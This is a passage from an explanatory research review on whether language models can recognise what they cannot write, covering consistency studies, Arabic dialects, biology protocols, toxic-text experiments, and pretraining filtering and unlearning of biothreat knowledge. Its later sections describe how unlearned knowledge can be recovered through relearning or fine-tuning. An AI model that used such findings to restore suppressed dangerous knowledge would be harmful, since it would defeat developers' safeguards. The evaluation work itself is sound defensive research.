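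Alpaca-30B, an open model, was better at recognising than generating on one task and worse on another. When it could write out its steps, it solved 44% of the number puzzles but judged 97% of proposed solutions correctly. When it rewrote sentences in a given style, such as making them funnier, GPT-4 approved 89% of the rewrites, but Alpaca picked the sentence with more of that style only 75% of the time, even though guessing could help only with picking. However, this task depends on taste, and GPT-4 may have been a lenient judge.

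Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca only on answers and verdicts that agreed with each other, without telling it which answers were right. After three rounds, average consistency rose from 65.1% to 94.1%. (The starting figure is higher than in the table because the model could now write out its steps in the arithmetic tasks.) Training on all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones, did not improve consistency.

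On factual questions, consistency rose from 79.9% to 96.4%, but answer accuracy rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%, and verdict accuracy from 65.4% to 69.6%. The model had mostly learnt to give verdicts that matched its answers, even when those answers were wrong. So a high consistency score is poor evidence that a model has stored the right answer, and a low one doesn't show whether the answer or the verdict was wrong.

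A model's generation and validation can also match on its first answer but differ on the alternatives. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, which correlates the scores a model gives all candidate answers when generating with the scores it gives them when validating. Suppose a model writes "Paris" as the capital of France and confirms it, but scores "Lyon" above "Marseille" when generating and below it when validating. The model is consistent by the older measure, but the correlation falls.

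Rodriguez and colleagues found a large gap by this measure in question answering, tasks about word meaning and next-word prediction. Training the model to rank candidates the same way in both roles narrowed the gap by 31.8% on average, and the improvement extended to new tasks and words. But a correlation treats both roles alike, so it can't show which is more accurate either.

### Facts that a model can state but not use

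In a follow-up to their experiments on invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model could make simple judgements about facts it had stored. The model had been trained on five varied biographies of each person and could state nearly everyone's birth date and university subject. They then trained it on questions about half of the people, such as whether Anya Briar Forger was born in an even-numbered month, and tested it on the other half. They also gave each of the 100 university subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score for the model to learn.

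The table compares a model trained to answer directly with one that wrote down the relevant facts first.

| Question | Baseline | Direct answer | Facts written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Which of two people studied the luckier subject? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
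| By how much do the two subjects differ in luckiness? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The model achieved its good result on even months only after training on questions about 50,000 people, which is a lot for a rule about 12 months. With 10,000 people, it reached only 76%. Direct answers about which subject was luckier stayed close to chance even when Allen-Zhu and Li used a larger model and 2.5 million training examples.

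Training the model to write the facts down didn't help it answer directly. A model trained both ways scored 99.6% at picking the luckier of two subjects when it wrote them down first, and 55.0% when it didn't. The weights were the same in both cases, so the facts and the luckiness scores must have been stored. Writing the subjects down put them in the model's context, where it could compare them. Allen-Zhu and Li note that GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers was even without writing out the sum, but those numbers were already in the prompt.

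These questions don't quite test recognition, because they give only a person's name and the model has to retrieve the fact before judging it. "Was Anya born in October?" would be a recognition question, and the model might answer it correctly. The experiment does show that a model can state a fact but be unable to use it in a simple judgement.

GPT-4 had a similar problem in 2023. It could state the birth dates of the celebrities in one test 99% of the time, but when it compared birth dates directly, it was right only 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the training data contained fewer examples for the earlier period. But people born in the same decade are also closer in age, so knowing roughly when they lived would help less. Models that reason before answering can write down the dates first,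 so this weakness should now appear mainly when reasoning is switched off.

### Defining a concept and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could apply concepts they could define. It used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined these concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to judge whether something was an example of a concept, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

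The "potemkin rate" is the error rate on these tasks for concepts a model had defined correctly. Across all seven models, it was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both writing and editing. However, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification figures so that guessing would score 1, which means the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples.

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this doubling for making the results harder to interpret. The post also halves the figures for writing and editing, which seems to be a mistake, because the paper's caption mentions scaling only for classification and the standard errors for writing are about what we would expect from unscaled figures. The post's other complaint, that the paper has no human baseline, is more serious.

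Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood these concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they base this on examples rather than measurements. They also acknowledge that a student who can recite the quadratic formula may not be able to apply it. Some of their material could be difficult for people too. For the psychological biases, they used 40 responses from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and had behavioural scientists label them. To check whether a definition was too weak a test of understanding, they also required several correct classifications, but the models then did only slightly better on further examples.

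This table shows actual error rates, with the doubled figures halved. The last column comes from a separate test in which a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged which it was.

| Model | Misclassified examples | Wrote wrong examples | Disagreed with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 4.5% |
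| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 2% |

Most of these models made more mistakes when writing examples than when classifying them, although a model could classify half of them correctly by guessing. So the results don't show that models can write examples they fail to recognise. The clearest gap is between defining a concept and using it in any way. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that don't rhyme, and then correctly says that they don't.

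The last column reports a test similar to the interrogative one, but with somewhat newer models. OpenAI's o3-mini, which like DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, disagreed with itself only 1.5% of the time. A model could still make many errors while rarely disagreeing with itself. DeepSeek-R1 wrote wrong examples 39% of the time in the main test, and if it made nearly as many mistakes here, it must have judged most of them correct.

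In another test, each model wrote new questions related to exam questions it had got right, answered them, and graded its own answers. It also graded answers it had deliberately made slightly wrong. The grades differed from what the researchers expected about 31% of the time. This figure combines cases where a model caught its own mistake with cases where it rejected a right answer.

In one example, Claude generated a correct answer that it then failed to recognise. It wrote a question about two people, in which the first person's father's grandfather was the brother of the second person's mother's grandfather. Claude correctly answered that the two would be third cousins, but rejected this answer when grading it.

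### Telling two patents apart

Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*, asked whether models fail at difficult judgements because they lack knowledge or because they don't use what they have. They showed Llama 3.1 8B pairs of patents with very similar wording and asked whether the two described the same invention. The right answer was always no, because patent examiners had approved each patent as a separate invention. The model said yes for about 70% of a sample of 5,000 pairs.

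Wu and colleagues then had the model write questions about background knowledge that might help, such as what a component does. Adding only the questions to the prompt reduced the errors a little. Adding the model's own answers reduced them much more, and answers based on retrieved scientific papers worked slightly better. Since most of the improvement came without outside information, they conclude that the model usually had the knowledge it needed but failed to use it.

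This explanation is plausible, but the experiment has a serious weakness. Every pair consisted of two different patents, so anything that made the model say "no" more often would have looked like better understanding. Adding separate questions and answers about each patent could have this effect just by making the two texts look less alike. Researchers could test this by adding the same kind of material to two descriptions of one invention and checking whether the model wrongly starts to call them different. Wu and colleagues did explore whether models can match an invention to a rewritten description, but the error rates above come only from pairs of different patents.

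The wording of the question also had a large effect. When Wu and colleagues asked whether the patents were different, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered yes for most pairs. It therefore tended to answer yes whichever way the question was worded, and this bias may explain much of the 70% error rate. Mistral 7B had the same tendency, while Qwen 2.5 7B tended to answer no.

It is also unclear how much of the model's own answers came from stored knowledge, because the patents were in the prompt and the model could have taken some of its answers from them. Wu and colleagues found that its answers and those based on papers covered similar topics, but answers on the same topic can contain very different information. Having the model answer the questions without seeing the patents could separate what it had stored from what it took from them.

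### Why judging can be harder than producing

One explanation is that generation can follow familiar patterns. West and colleagues point out that training directly rewards a model for reproducing text, and rewards understanding only where it helps the model do so. A model has probably seen many definitions of a Shakespearean sonnet, but it may never have seen the poem it has to classify. A model writing freely can also avoid difficult material, but when judging it has to handle whatever the tester supplies. This explanation fits the results on definitions quite well, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT rejected 7+8=15, which must also have been very familiar.

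Hard distractors better explain the results on news summaries, where changing only the wrong options took GPT-4 from a perfect score to below chance. They can't explain the results on biographies, because the questions about birth months and subjects had no written distractors.

Judgement prompts can also add task demands, such as understanding how the question is framed or giving a verdict before retrieving the relevant fact. This explanation has the best evidence of the three. The biography model's accuracy rose from near chance to almost perfect when it could write the facts first, and Llama's verdict on the patents often depended on whether the question used "same" or "different". Because the weights stayed the same in both cases, a wrong verdict, like a wrong open answer, is only weak evidence that a model hasn't stored the fact.

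### Finding both directions on the same facts

If each fact had a single strength in memory, and recognising it always took less strength than generating it, a model would recognise every fact that it could generate. A few exceptions would not disprove this account, because a model's answers can vary between attempts. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of generating each answer and a 90% chance of recognising it, and the results are independent. On average, it would generate but fail to recognise 6% of the answers by chance. Researchers therefore need to repeat both tests on each fact.

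Even if models consistently did better at generation than recognition, the reason could be a harder recognition test. Most of the studies above compared different tasks, or used distractors that made recognition unusually difficult. They show that recognition isn't always easier, but a single ability could still underlie both tasks.

The earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues on invented celebrities provides better evidence. Llama 3 8B was much better at stating a celebrity's name when the description had come first in training, but much better at picking the name from a list when the name had come first. If picking a name were just an easier version of stating it, the model should also have been better at picking the names it was better at stating.

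This is close to a double dissociation, but the two groups contained different facts. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same facts, reversing the order of each fact for the second copy. For any given name, one copy should then be able to state it but not pick it out, and the other should be able to pick it out but not state it. Researchers would also need to use the same distractors for both copies, vary the position of the right answer, and repeat each question in several wordings.

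They should also test recognition with yes/no questions instead of a list, because the listed names may mislead the model. If the model could confirm the right name and reject wrong ones, the list would be the problem. If it failed these questions too, this would be much stronger evidence that it could generate a name it couldn't recognise. Even then, as with the patients, both copies could have the same fact stored.

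## Can a model classify a kind of text that it cannot write?

Most of the experiments so far tested single facts, such as a date or a name. A whole domain, such as Moroccan Arabic or laboratory protocols, has its own vocabulary and structure as well as many facts. A model needs very little of this information to label a text as belonging to the domain, so a correct label is weak evidence that the model has stored what it would need to write one.

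### Why a label needs so little knowledge

Bayes' rule shows what an ideal labeller needs to know. For a text t and a domain D:

P(D | t) / P(not D | t) = [P(t | D) / P(t | not D)] × [P(D) / P(not D)]

The left side is the odds that the text belongs to the domain. The last term is the odds before anyone reads the text, which are 1 if half of the test texts come from the domain. The label then depends only on the likelihood ratio, which compares the text's probability inside the domain with its probability outside. To write in the domain, a model needs P(t | D) itself, because it has to make good texts more probable than bad ones.

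Two models can therefore have very different pictures of a domain and still label texts in the same way. Suppose two models read a protocol with its steps in the right order, and then a copy with the steps shuffled. These are invented probabilities:

| | Right order, inside the domain | Right order, outside | Shuffled, inside | Shuffled, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁻⁷⁰ |
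| Model B | 10⁻⁴⁵ | 10⁻⁶⁵ | 10⁻⁴⁵ | 10⁻⁶⁵ |

The likelihood ratio is 10²⁰ for both models on both texts, so both models will label each text as a protocol with the same confidence. But model A assigns the correct order a probability ten billion times higher than the shuffled one, while model B assigns them equal probability and would write the steps in any order. Two models with equal prior odds give the same label even if their ratios differ, as long as both ratios are on the same side of 1.

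Conversely, a model trained only on sonnets might write good ones but be unable to label any text, because it could not estimate how probable a text is outside the domain.

A model can score well on a classification test by checking for a single word. Suppose a technical word occurs in 90% of a domain's texts and 5% of other texts, and the test contains equal numbers of each. A model that labels by this word alone will correctly label 90% of the domain's texts and 95% of the others, or 92.5% overall. With three such words that occur independently, a majority vote would be right 98.2% of the time. Recognising these words does not help the model put a ten-step procedure in order. Ten steps have 3,628,800 possible orders, so picking the right one takes about 21.8 bits of information, while a yes/no label takes at most one bit.

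(The score also depends on the mix of texts. If only one text in 100 came from the domain, a text containing the word would belong to it just 15% of the time.)

Developers use classifiers of this kind to choose training data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) describes one used for Google's PaLM and GLaM models, which picks out text resembling Wikipedia and books. It uses the words in a document but ignores their order, so it could not write an encyclopaedia article.

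### Arabic dialects

Arabic speakers grow up with a local dialect and later learn Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. In *AL-QASIDA*, Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024) tested how well nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, handled the dialects of eight countries. In one task, the model received a request in a dialect and was supposed to reply in the same dialect. In another, the request was in English and named the dialect to use.

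Two classifiers then scored each reply. One estimated how dialectal it was, from 0 (pure Standard Arabic) to 1, and the other estimated the probability that it came from the right country. The final score was the product of the two.

When the request was in a dialect, almost all scores were below 0.5. When it was in English, only GPT-4o scored above 0.13, and only for half of the dialects. When the models failed, they mostly answered in Standard Arabic rather than in the wrong dialect. One of the researchers needed 14 turns of conversation to get ChatGPT to use Egyptian Arabic.

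Robinson and colleagues measured understanding by having the models translate dialect sentences into English. The models did this better than they translated English into a dialect. The researchers conclude that the models understand dialects better than they produce them, and call this an apparent reversal of the Generative AI Paradox that West and colleagues proposed.

However, nobody asked the models to name the dialect of a sentence, so this comparison is not between labelling and writing. The two translation scores aren't directly comparable either. Both measure overlap with a reference translation, but Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so a good translation into a dialect may match fewer of the reference's words than an equally good one into English. The scores for written replies can also be too low, because neighbouring dialects share many sentences. A perfect reply that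 is equally natural in Syria and Jordan might get only 0.5 from the country classifier, so the researchers also report scores that count any dialect from the right region.

Human judges confirmed the problem in two of the models, GPT-4o and Command-R+. Two native speakers of Egyptian Arabic and one of Syrian Arabic found the models' replies fluent and relevant, but mostly not in the right dialect. When the models did use a dialect, their writing was not noticeably less fluent, although this result comes from only 50 prompts per model.

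So the models could apparently write in these dialects but usually didn't. When the researchers put five examples in the prompt, Command-R+ scored higher on every kind of text. Five examples contain only a small part of a dialect, so the model must have stored much of the rest, unless it raised its score by copying a few typical words. Robinson and colleagues suspect that post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, makes models less likely to use dialects. The Command models did write more dialect before post-training, but partly because they tended to repeat the prompt.

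These models are now old, and newer work has not filled the gap in the comparison. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) uses only one task from *AL-QASIDA*, in which models must reply in the dialect of the request.

### Protocols and poems

A biological protocol is a list of steps for an experiment, where the order and the quantities matter. *BioProBench* (2025) uses about 27,000 protocols to build five kinds of task: answering questions about a protocol, ordering its steps, correcting errors, reasoning about it and writing one. The best models scored about 70% on tasks that required only surface understanding. A later version tested ten models and found that their general comprehension was high but that they did much worse on tasks that required deep reasoning or exact quantities.

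These tasks come from the same collection of protocols, but their scores aren't directly comparable. A model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, but it has almost no chance of guessing the order of ten steps. Written protocols are harder to score, because there are many correct ways to describe the same experiment. A lower score for writing could therefore mean that the model doesn't know the procedure, or only that its description differs from the reference.

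Some tests of protocol writing may not test generation. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) argues that most protocol-writing tests only have the model restate the original protocol. If the steps are already in the prompt, the model can write a good protocol without having stored any of them.

For poetry, researchers have studied labelling and writing separately. In *Sonnet or Not, Bot?*, Walsh, Preus and Antoniak (2024) had models identify the form of more than 4,100 poems that experts had labelled. The models were surprisingly good at recognising forms with fixed rules, even rare ones such as the sestina, but struggled with forms with no fixed structure. Walsh and Preus (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write poems in 24 forms and styles, on about 40 subjects. *POEMetric* later compared poems by 30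 models with 203 human poems in seven fixed forms.

We can't combine these results into a single estimate of the gap between classifying and writing poems, because the studies used different poems, forms and measures. A model can also identify some fixed forms without knowing anything about rhyme or metre. For example, it can tell a sonnet from a villanelle by counting lines, because a sonnet has 14 and a villanelle has 19. Or it may have seen a famous poem on a website that named its form.

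A person can recognise a sestina without being able to write one. The form has six stanzas of six lines, and the same six words end the lines of every stanza in a new, prescribed order. Someone who notices the repeated words can label the poem correctly, but a poet also has to choose the right order from 720 possibilities for each stanza. A model that knows the rule can work out the order, but it then has to write lines that lead naturally to those words.

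### Rewriting Wikipedia and the news

A model can also write text that clearly belongs to a domain but doesn't cover the domain's full range. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) gave models the first 256 words of Wikipedia articles or the first 180 words of news articles and had them write the rest. For "Explain Like I'm Five", an online forum where people answer questions in simple terms, they gave the models only the question's title. They then compared the sentence structure and readability of the new texts with those of the originals.

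This table shows the US school grade needed to read the Wikipedia and news texts, according to a formula based on the length of words and sentences:

| Texts | Average grade | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, original | 10.8 | 2.7 |
| Wikipedia, by Llama 2 70B | 12.4 | 2.1 |
| News, original | 12.6 | 8.2 |
| News, by Llama 2 70B | 12.7 | 2.1 |
| News, by Llama 3.3 70B | 13.8 | 3.2 |

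The models' texts varied less than the originals on nearly every measure, and very complex sentences were rarer. On average, the models' Wikipedia and news texts were mostly more complex than the originals, while their forum answers were easier to read. Ju and colleagues infer that the models distinguish between the domains but exaggerate the differences. Llama 2 also praised its subjects, which breaks Wikipedia's rule on neutrality. For example, its article on the letter "a" calls the letter "important and versatile". It also ended articles with a formal conclusion.

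The prompt may explain part of this, because it asked for at least 700 words and suggested adding historical context and notable events, while the original Wikipedia articles averaged only 442 words. A model may well add a conclusion to reach the required length. The spread in readability among the original news articles is also suspiciously large. Some of it may come from stray lists or broken text, since the researchers calculated readability before cleaning the data. But the sentence measures, calculated after cleaning, showed mostly the same narrowing.

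Ju and colleagues note that any competent reader could match the original texts to their domains, but they did not test whether the models could. Judging by the likelihood ratio, a model could do this well even if it wrote only typical articles. An unusual Wikipedia article may be a thousand times more probable as Wikipedia than as news, and a typical one a million times, but both get the same label. Rare kinds of article matter much more for writing, because a model that never produces them has missed part of the domain.

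### Removing toxic text from the training data

Experiments on toxic language test more directly whether recognition and generation depend on the same training material. Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of C4, a large collection of web pages. They scored every document with the Perspective API, a classifier of toxic language, and removed those that scored above a chosen threshold, or, in one version, the least toxic ones.

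| Documents removed | Data left | Change in toxic generation | Change in detection | Score on the hardest detection test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | – | 84.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | 82.8 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | 75.6 |
| The least toxic | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | 85.7 |

Generation and detection of toxic text both declined when the researchers removed toxic text, and both increased when they removed the least toxic text. With the strictest filter, generation fell ten times as much as detection. The two changes are not comparable, so this difference does not show that a model can recognise toxic language after seeing very little of it.

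Before the detection tests, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text. The filtered models could therefore learn to detect toxic language from these examples, even if they had not learned to do so earlier. The models received no such fine-tuning before the generation tests. Longpre and colleagues also used the Perspective API both to select documents for removal and to score the toxicity of the models' writing, so the filter removed the same kind of text that the generation test counted. The detection tests used other definitions of toxicity.

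The detection percentages also include what a model would score by guessing. On the hardest test, which contains examples written to fool classifiers, the strictest filter lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6. If guessing would score about 50, the model lost a quarter of its advantage over guessing. On the two easier tests, the score fell by less than two points. Recognition therefore depended more on the removed text when the test was harder. Some of the decline may be unrelated to toxicity, though, because the strictest filter removed 39% of the data and the models also got worse at answering ordinary questions.

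### Adding toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, dealt with some of these problems by adding toxic text while keeping the amount of clean text constant. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with text from 4chan, an online forum with few rules, which made up to 25% of the data. They tested detection without fine-tuning, by giving each model four worked examples in the prompt and asking whether a text was toxic.

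Detection kept improving as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose. Activation probes on individual attention heads were also about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on none, and a few heads improved more. Without any intervention, the models also wrote more toxic text as the share rose to 20%.

The result changed when the researchers discouraged toxic writing, either with a prompt asking for respectful text or by steering, which shifts the model's activations away from the direction associated with toxicity. This table shows how toxic the models' continuations were, on a scale from 0 to 100:

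| Training data | No intervention | Prompt | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 32.1 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| With 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 29.1 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text wrote the most toxic text without steering and the least when steered away from toxicity. Li and colleagues explain that it had learnt a more distinct representation of toxicity, which steering could suppress with less effect on anything else. Strong steering still made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and steering was less effective when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data. How much toxic text a model writes is therefore a poor guide to what it has stored about toxic language.

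The two experiments suggest that toxic text helps a model both recognise and produce toxic language, but they don't show that the two abilities need the same material. A model might learn to recognise an insult from a calm article that explains why it is offensive, and the Perspective API might give that article a low toxicity score. Similarly, a model could learn to label a sonnet from a textbook definition without reading many sonnets. This matters to developers who filter out dangerous technical knowledge, because descriptions of a subject may remain after they remove the detailed instructions.

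Researchers could test this by training one model on a domain's texts without any commentary on them, and another on the commentary without the texts. If the second model labelled the domain's texts about as well as the first but wrote much worse ones, classifying and writing would depend on partly different training material.

### Recognition tests that require more knowledge

A better recognition test compares texts from within the domain. For example, a model might have to choose between a correct protocol and a copy with two steps swapped. Both texts contain the same words, so a classifier that only counts words will score 50%. A model that scores higher must use their order. Researchers can make similar pairs by changing a temperature or a quantity, or by breaking a sonnet's rhyme scheme.

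Each pair of steps tests only a small part of the procedure. Ten steps form 45 pairs, and a model that knew which step came first in every pair would know the whole order. But a model that got each pair right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 45 right only about 10% of the time. A model can therefore score high on pairs and still rarely produce a correct procedure.

Finding an error is harder than comparing two versions, because the model has no correct copy to look at. *K-Bench* (2026) describes BioLP-bench, a benchmark that inserts errors into protocols for models to detect. If one of ten steps is wrong, a random guess finds it 10% of the time. Some protocols should contain no error, because otherwise the model can just pick the least plausible step. The wrong step should also match the style of the others, or the model could spot it from the wording, as it can with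 some wrong options in multiple-choice tests. If the model must also replace the wrong value with the right one, the task becomes generation.

Ordering shuffled steps requires still more, since guessing will almost never succeed. But the wording can give away part of the order without any knowledge of biology. A step that begins "Discard the remaining liquid" can't come first, and one that mentions "the mixture from the previous step" must come after a mixing step. Researchers can remove such phrases, or check how well people outside the field do on the same protocols. They should also accept every order that works, because some steps can be swapped. Even a perfect score would not show that the model could have come up with the steps, since the test supplies all of them.

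A simple classifier trained on word counts is a useful baseline for any of these tests. In the example with one technical word, a model that labels 94% of texts correctly does only slightly better than a rule based on that word. The score therefore can't show that the model has any other knowledge, though it doesn't prove that the model used the word. On pairs with the same words in a different order, the baseline falls to 50%, so a score of 94% would be much stronger evidence.

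Tests of writing also need to go beyond familiar text, since a model that reproduces a published protocol may have memorised it. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) turns changes that scientists made to published protocols into 149 open questions. The scoring guide checks whether the answer accounts for what else must change. For example, if a scientist doubles the size of a sample, later quantities may need to change. Researchers could turn the same questions into a recognition test by having models choose between the scientist's version and one that misses a necessary change. They could then compare recognition and writing on the same protocols, which none of the studies of dialect, verse or rewritten articles has done.

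## What do tests show after knowledge has been filtered out or unlearned?

Developers can try to keep a subject out of a model by filtering or unlearning. Filtering removes documents about the subject before training. Unlearning trains a finished model further until it no longer shows the knowledge. If filtering works, the model has nothing to retrieve. After unlearning, a low test score could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model still stores it without expressing it, in which case someone with access to the weights might bring it back.

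### Filtering biology papers out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed any document containing two or more terms from a list of about 6,000 terms, which excluded 8 to 9% of the documents. Their weak filter used a small classifier to readmit some of the documents rejected from the last stage of training.

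The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about fairly harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on it. To remove such shortcuts, the researchers dropped the 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a 1,076-question version that they call "cloze", but it uses likelihood scoring, so it still tests recognition.

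| Training data | Multiple choice without shortcut questions | Likelihood scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% |

Random guessing would give 25% on both multiple choice and likelihood scoring. On 868 questions, it would rarely score above 28%. A blog post about the work, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, describes the filtered models as close to chance, which is true of likelihood scoring but less so of multiple choice. The weak filter removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on multiple choice, and over 80% of it on likelihood scoring. The filtered models may have used general biology to eliminate some options, or relied on cues that the cleaning missed.

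The strong filter lowered accuracy on the dropped questions from 73% to 49%. This removed about half of the models' advantage over guessing, about the same proportion as on the other questions. If models had answered the dropped questions only from the length or style of the options, filtering out biology should have made little difference. So many of the shortcuts probably required some knowledge of the subject, perhaps enough to infer the missing question.

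The filtered models might also have done worse because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 practice questions. Both improved by about two points, so the gap remained.

Neither test required the models to write an answer. But a model that can't pick out the right answer is unlikely to write it, unless something other than missing knowledge interferes with its choice.

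Even a strict filter can miss some material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects, suggests that models can learn from short passages in otherwise unrelated documents. It tested its models with both free-response and multiple-choice questions.

### When the answer is in the prompt

A model with no stored knowledge of a subject may still be able to answer questions about it when the prompt contains the relevant information. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but when given it they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

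Researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it encounters a forbidden subject. Circuit-broken models often failed even when given an abstract containing the information they needed, so their failure without it is poor evidence that they had stored nothing. A filtered model that answers correctly with the abstract but not without it can use the information, which makes missing knowledge the obvious explanation for its failure.

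### Training the models again

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another test, relearning, in which researchers expose the model to some of the removed material, in the prompt or by fine-tuning, and see how much of the rest returns. In unlearned models, exposure to a small amount of the material often brings back a lot of the rest.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on papers from the filtered subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking lost its effect much sooner. But the training papers included some the question writers had used, so a model could have been learning the answers for the first time. Fast improvement could mean that the model had kept some knowledge of the subject, or just that the material was easy to learn.

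Their other experiment avoids this problem by training the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The circuit-breaking models regained much of their lost performance, while the filtered models did not improve. Since the filtered models learned nothing useful for the test from the same text, the circuit-breaking models must have recovered knowledge they already had.

Slow relearning is harder to interpret. *DETER* (2026) filtered medical documents out of its models' training data and, in some of the models, also suppressed medical knowledge during training. At every model size, adding suppression more than doubled the paper's measure of resistance to later fine-tuning. Leaving out documents can't by itself explain the extra resistance, because both groups of models were trained without them.

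*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) similarly shows that slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge is absent. In its experiment on the models from *Deep Ignorance*, some of the unfiltered model's weights were rewritten, without any training, in a way that left its outputs unchanged. The model then recovered more slowly under fine-tuning than the strongly filtered one, although it still stored exactly as much knowledge as before. Relearning speed therefore depends partly on how the weights are arranged.

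### From 33.7% to 30.8%

Anthropic published a similar filtering experiment in the same month, August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant fall on the harmless tests. They report this as a 33% relative reduction, which they calculate from the distance above chance:

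(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept 67% of its advantage over guessing. After the usual correction for guessing, the estimated share of questions it could answer without guessing fell from about 12% to 8%.

Both scores have a reported uncertainty of ±0.4 points. If these are standard errors, the fall is very unlikely to be random variation, but the true relative reduction could be from about 22% to 44%. The relative reduction also depends on the assumed chance level. If a model with no relevant knowledge would score 28% instead of 25% with the help of cues in the answer options, the same 2.9-point fall would be a reduction of 51%.

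Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds for the classifier, and the 33% they report is for one they selected. If they chose it using the same test scores, the figure may be somewhat too high. Adding a second classifier, which had done best on their artificial test documents, slightly raised the model's score on the harmful questions.

Because the starting score was so low, the experiment can show that the filter had an effect but not much about how well it would work on a model that knew the subject. A model that knew half of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 62.5%, and losing a third of that knowledge would lower its score to 50%. A drop of that size would make it much easier to study which kinds of question were affected and whether the model could still produce the answers. Chen and colleagues did not test open answers, and they leave the effects of later fine-tuning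 and of information in the prompt to future work.

### Multiple choice and open answers after unlearning

Test format matters even more after unlearning, because unlearning can damage the model's ability to answer at all. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested it on WMDP with and without answer options. They used another model to measure how often the open answers implied the right one. Before unlearning, Llama scored 70% on this measure.

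Two common unlearning methods left models with almost identical scores on multiple choice but different scores on open answers. NPO, which lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten, left the model with 28% on multiple choice and 2% on open answers. RMU, which pushes the model's activations on that text in a random direction, left it with 27% and 16%.

The NPO model's worse result on the open test doesn't show that NPO removed more knowledge, because the model had also become worse at writing. It answered one question by repeating "@nate", and it scored only 46% on MMLU, compared with 60% for the RMU model. As with the pruned models, an answer may still be stored even if the model fails to write it sensibly. Fan and colleagues also found that NPO had pushed the scores for all four option letters down to a similar level, so a wrong choice didn't mean that another answer scored much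 higher.

Results differed again in their relearning tests, where a hundred steps of training on the removed subject brought back more of it than training on unrelated tasks did. NPO and similar methods generally resisted training on the removed subject better than RMU did, but on multiple choice, RMU resisted training on unrelated tasks better than NPO did. A single relearning score would therefore hide much of the difference between the methods.

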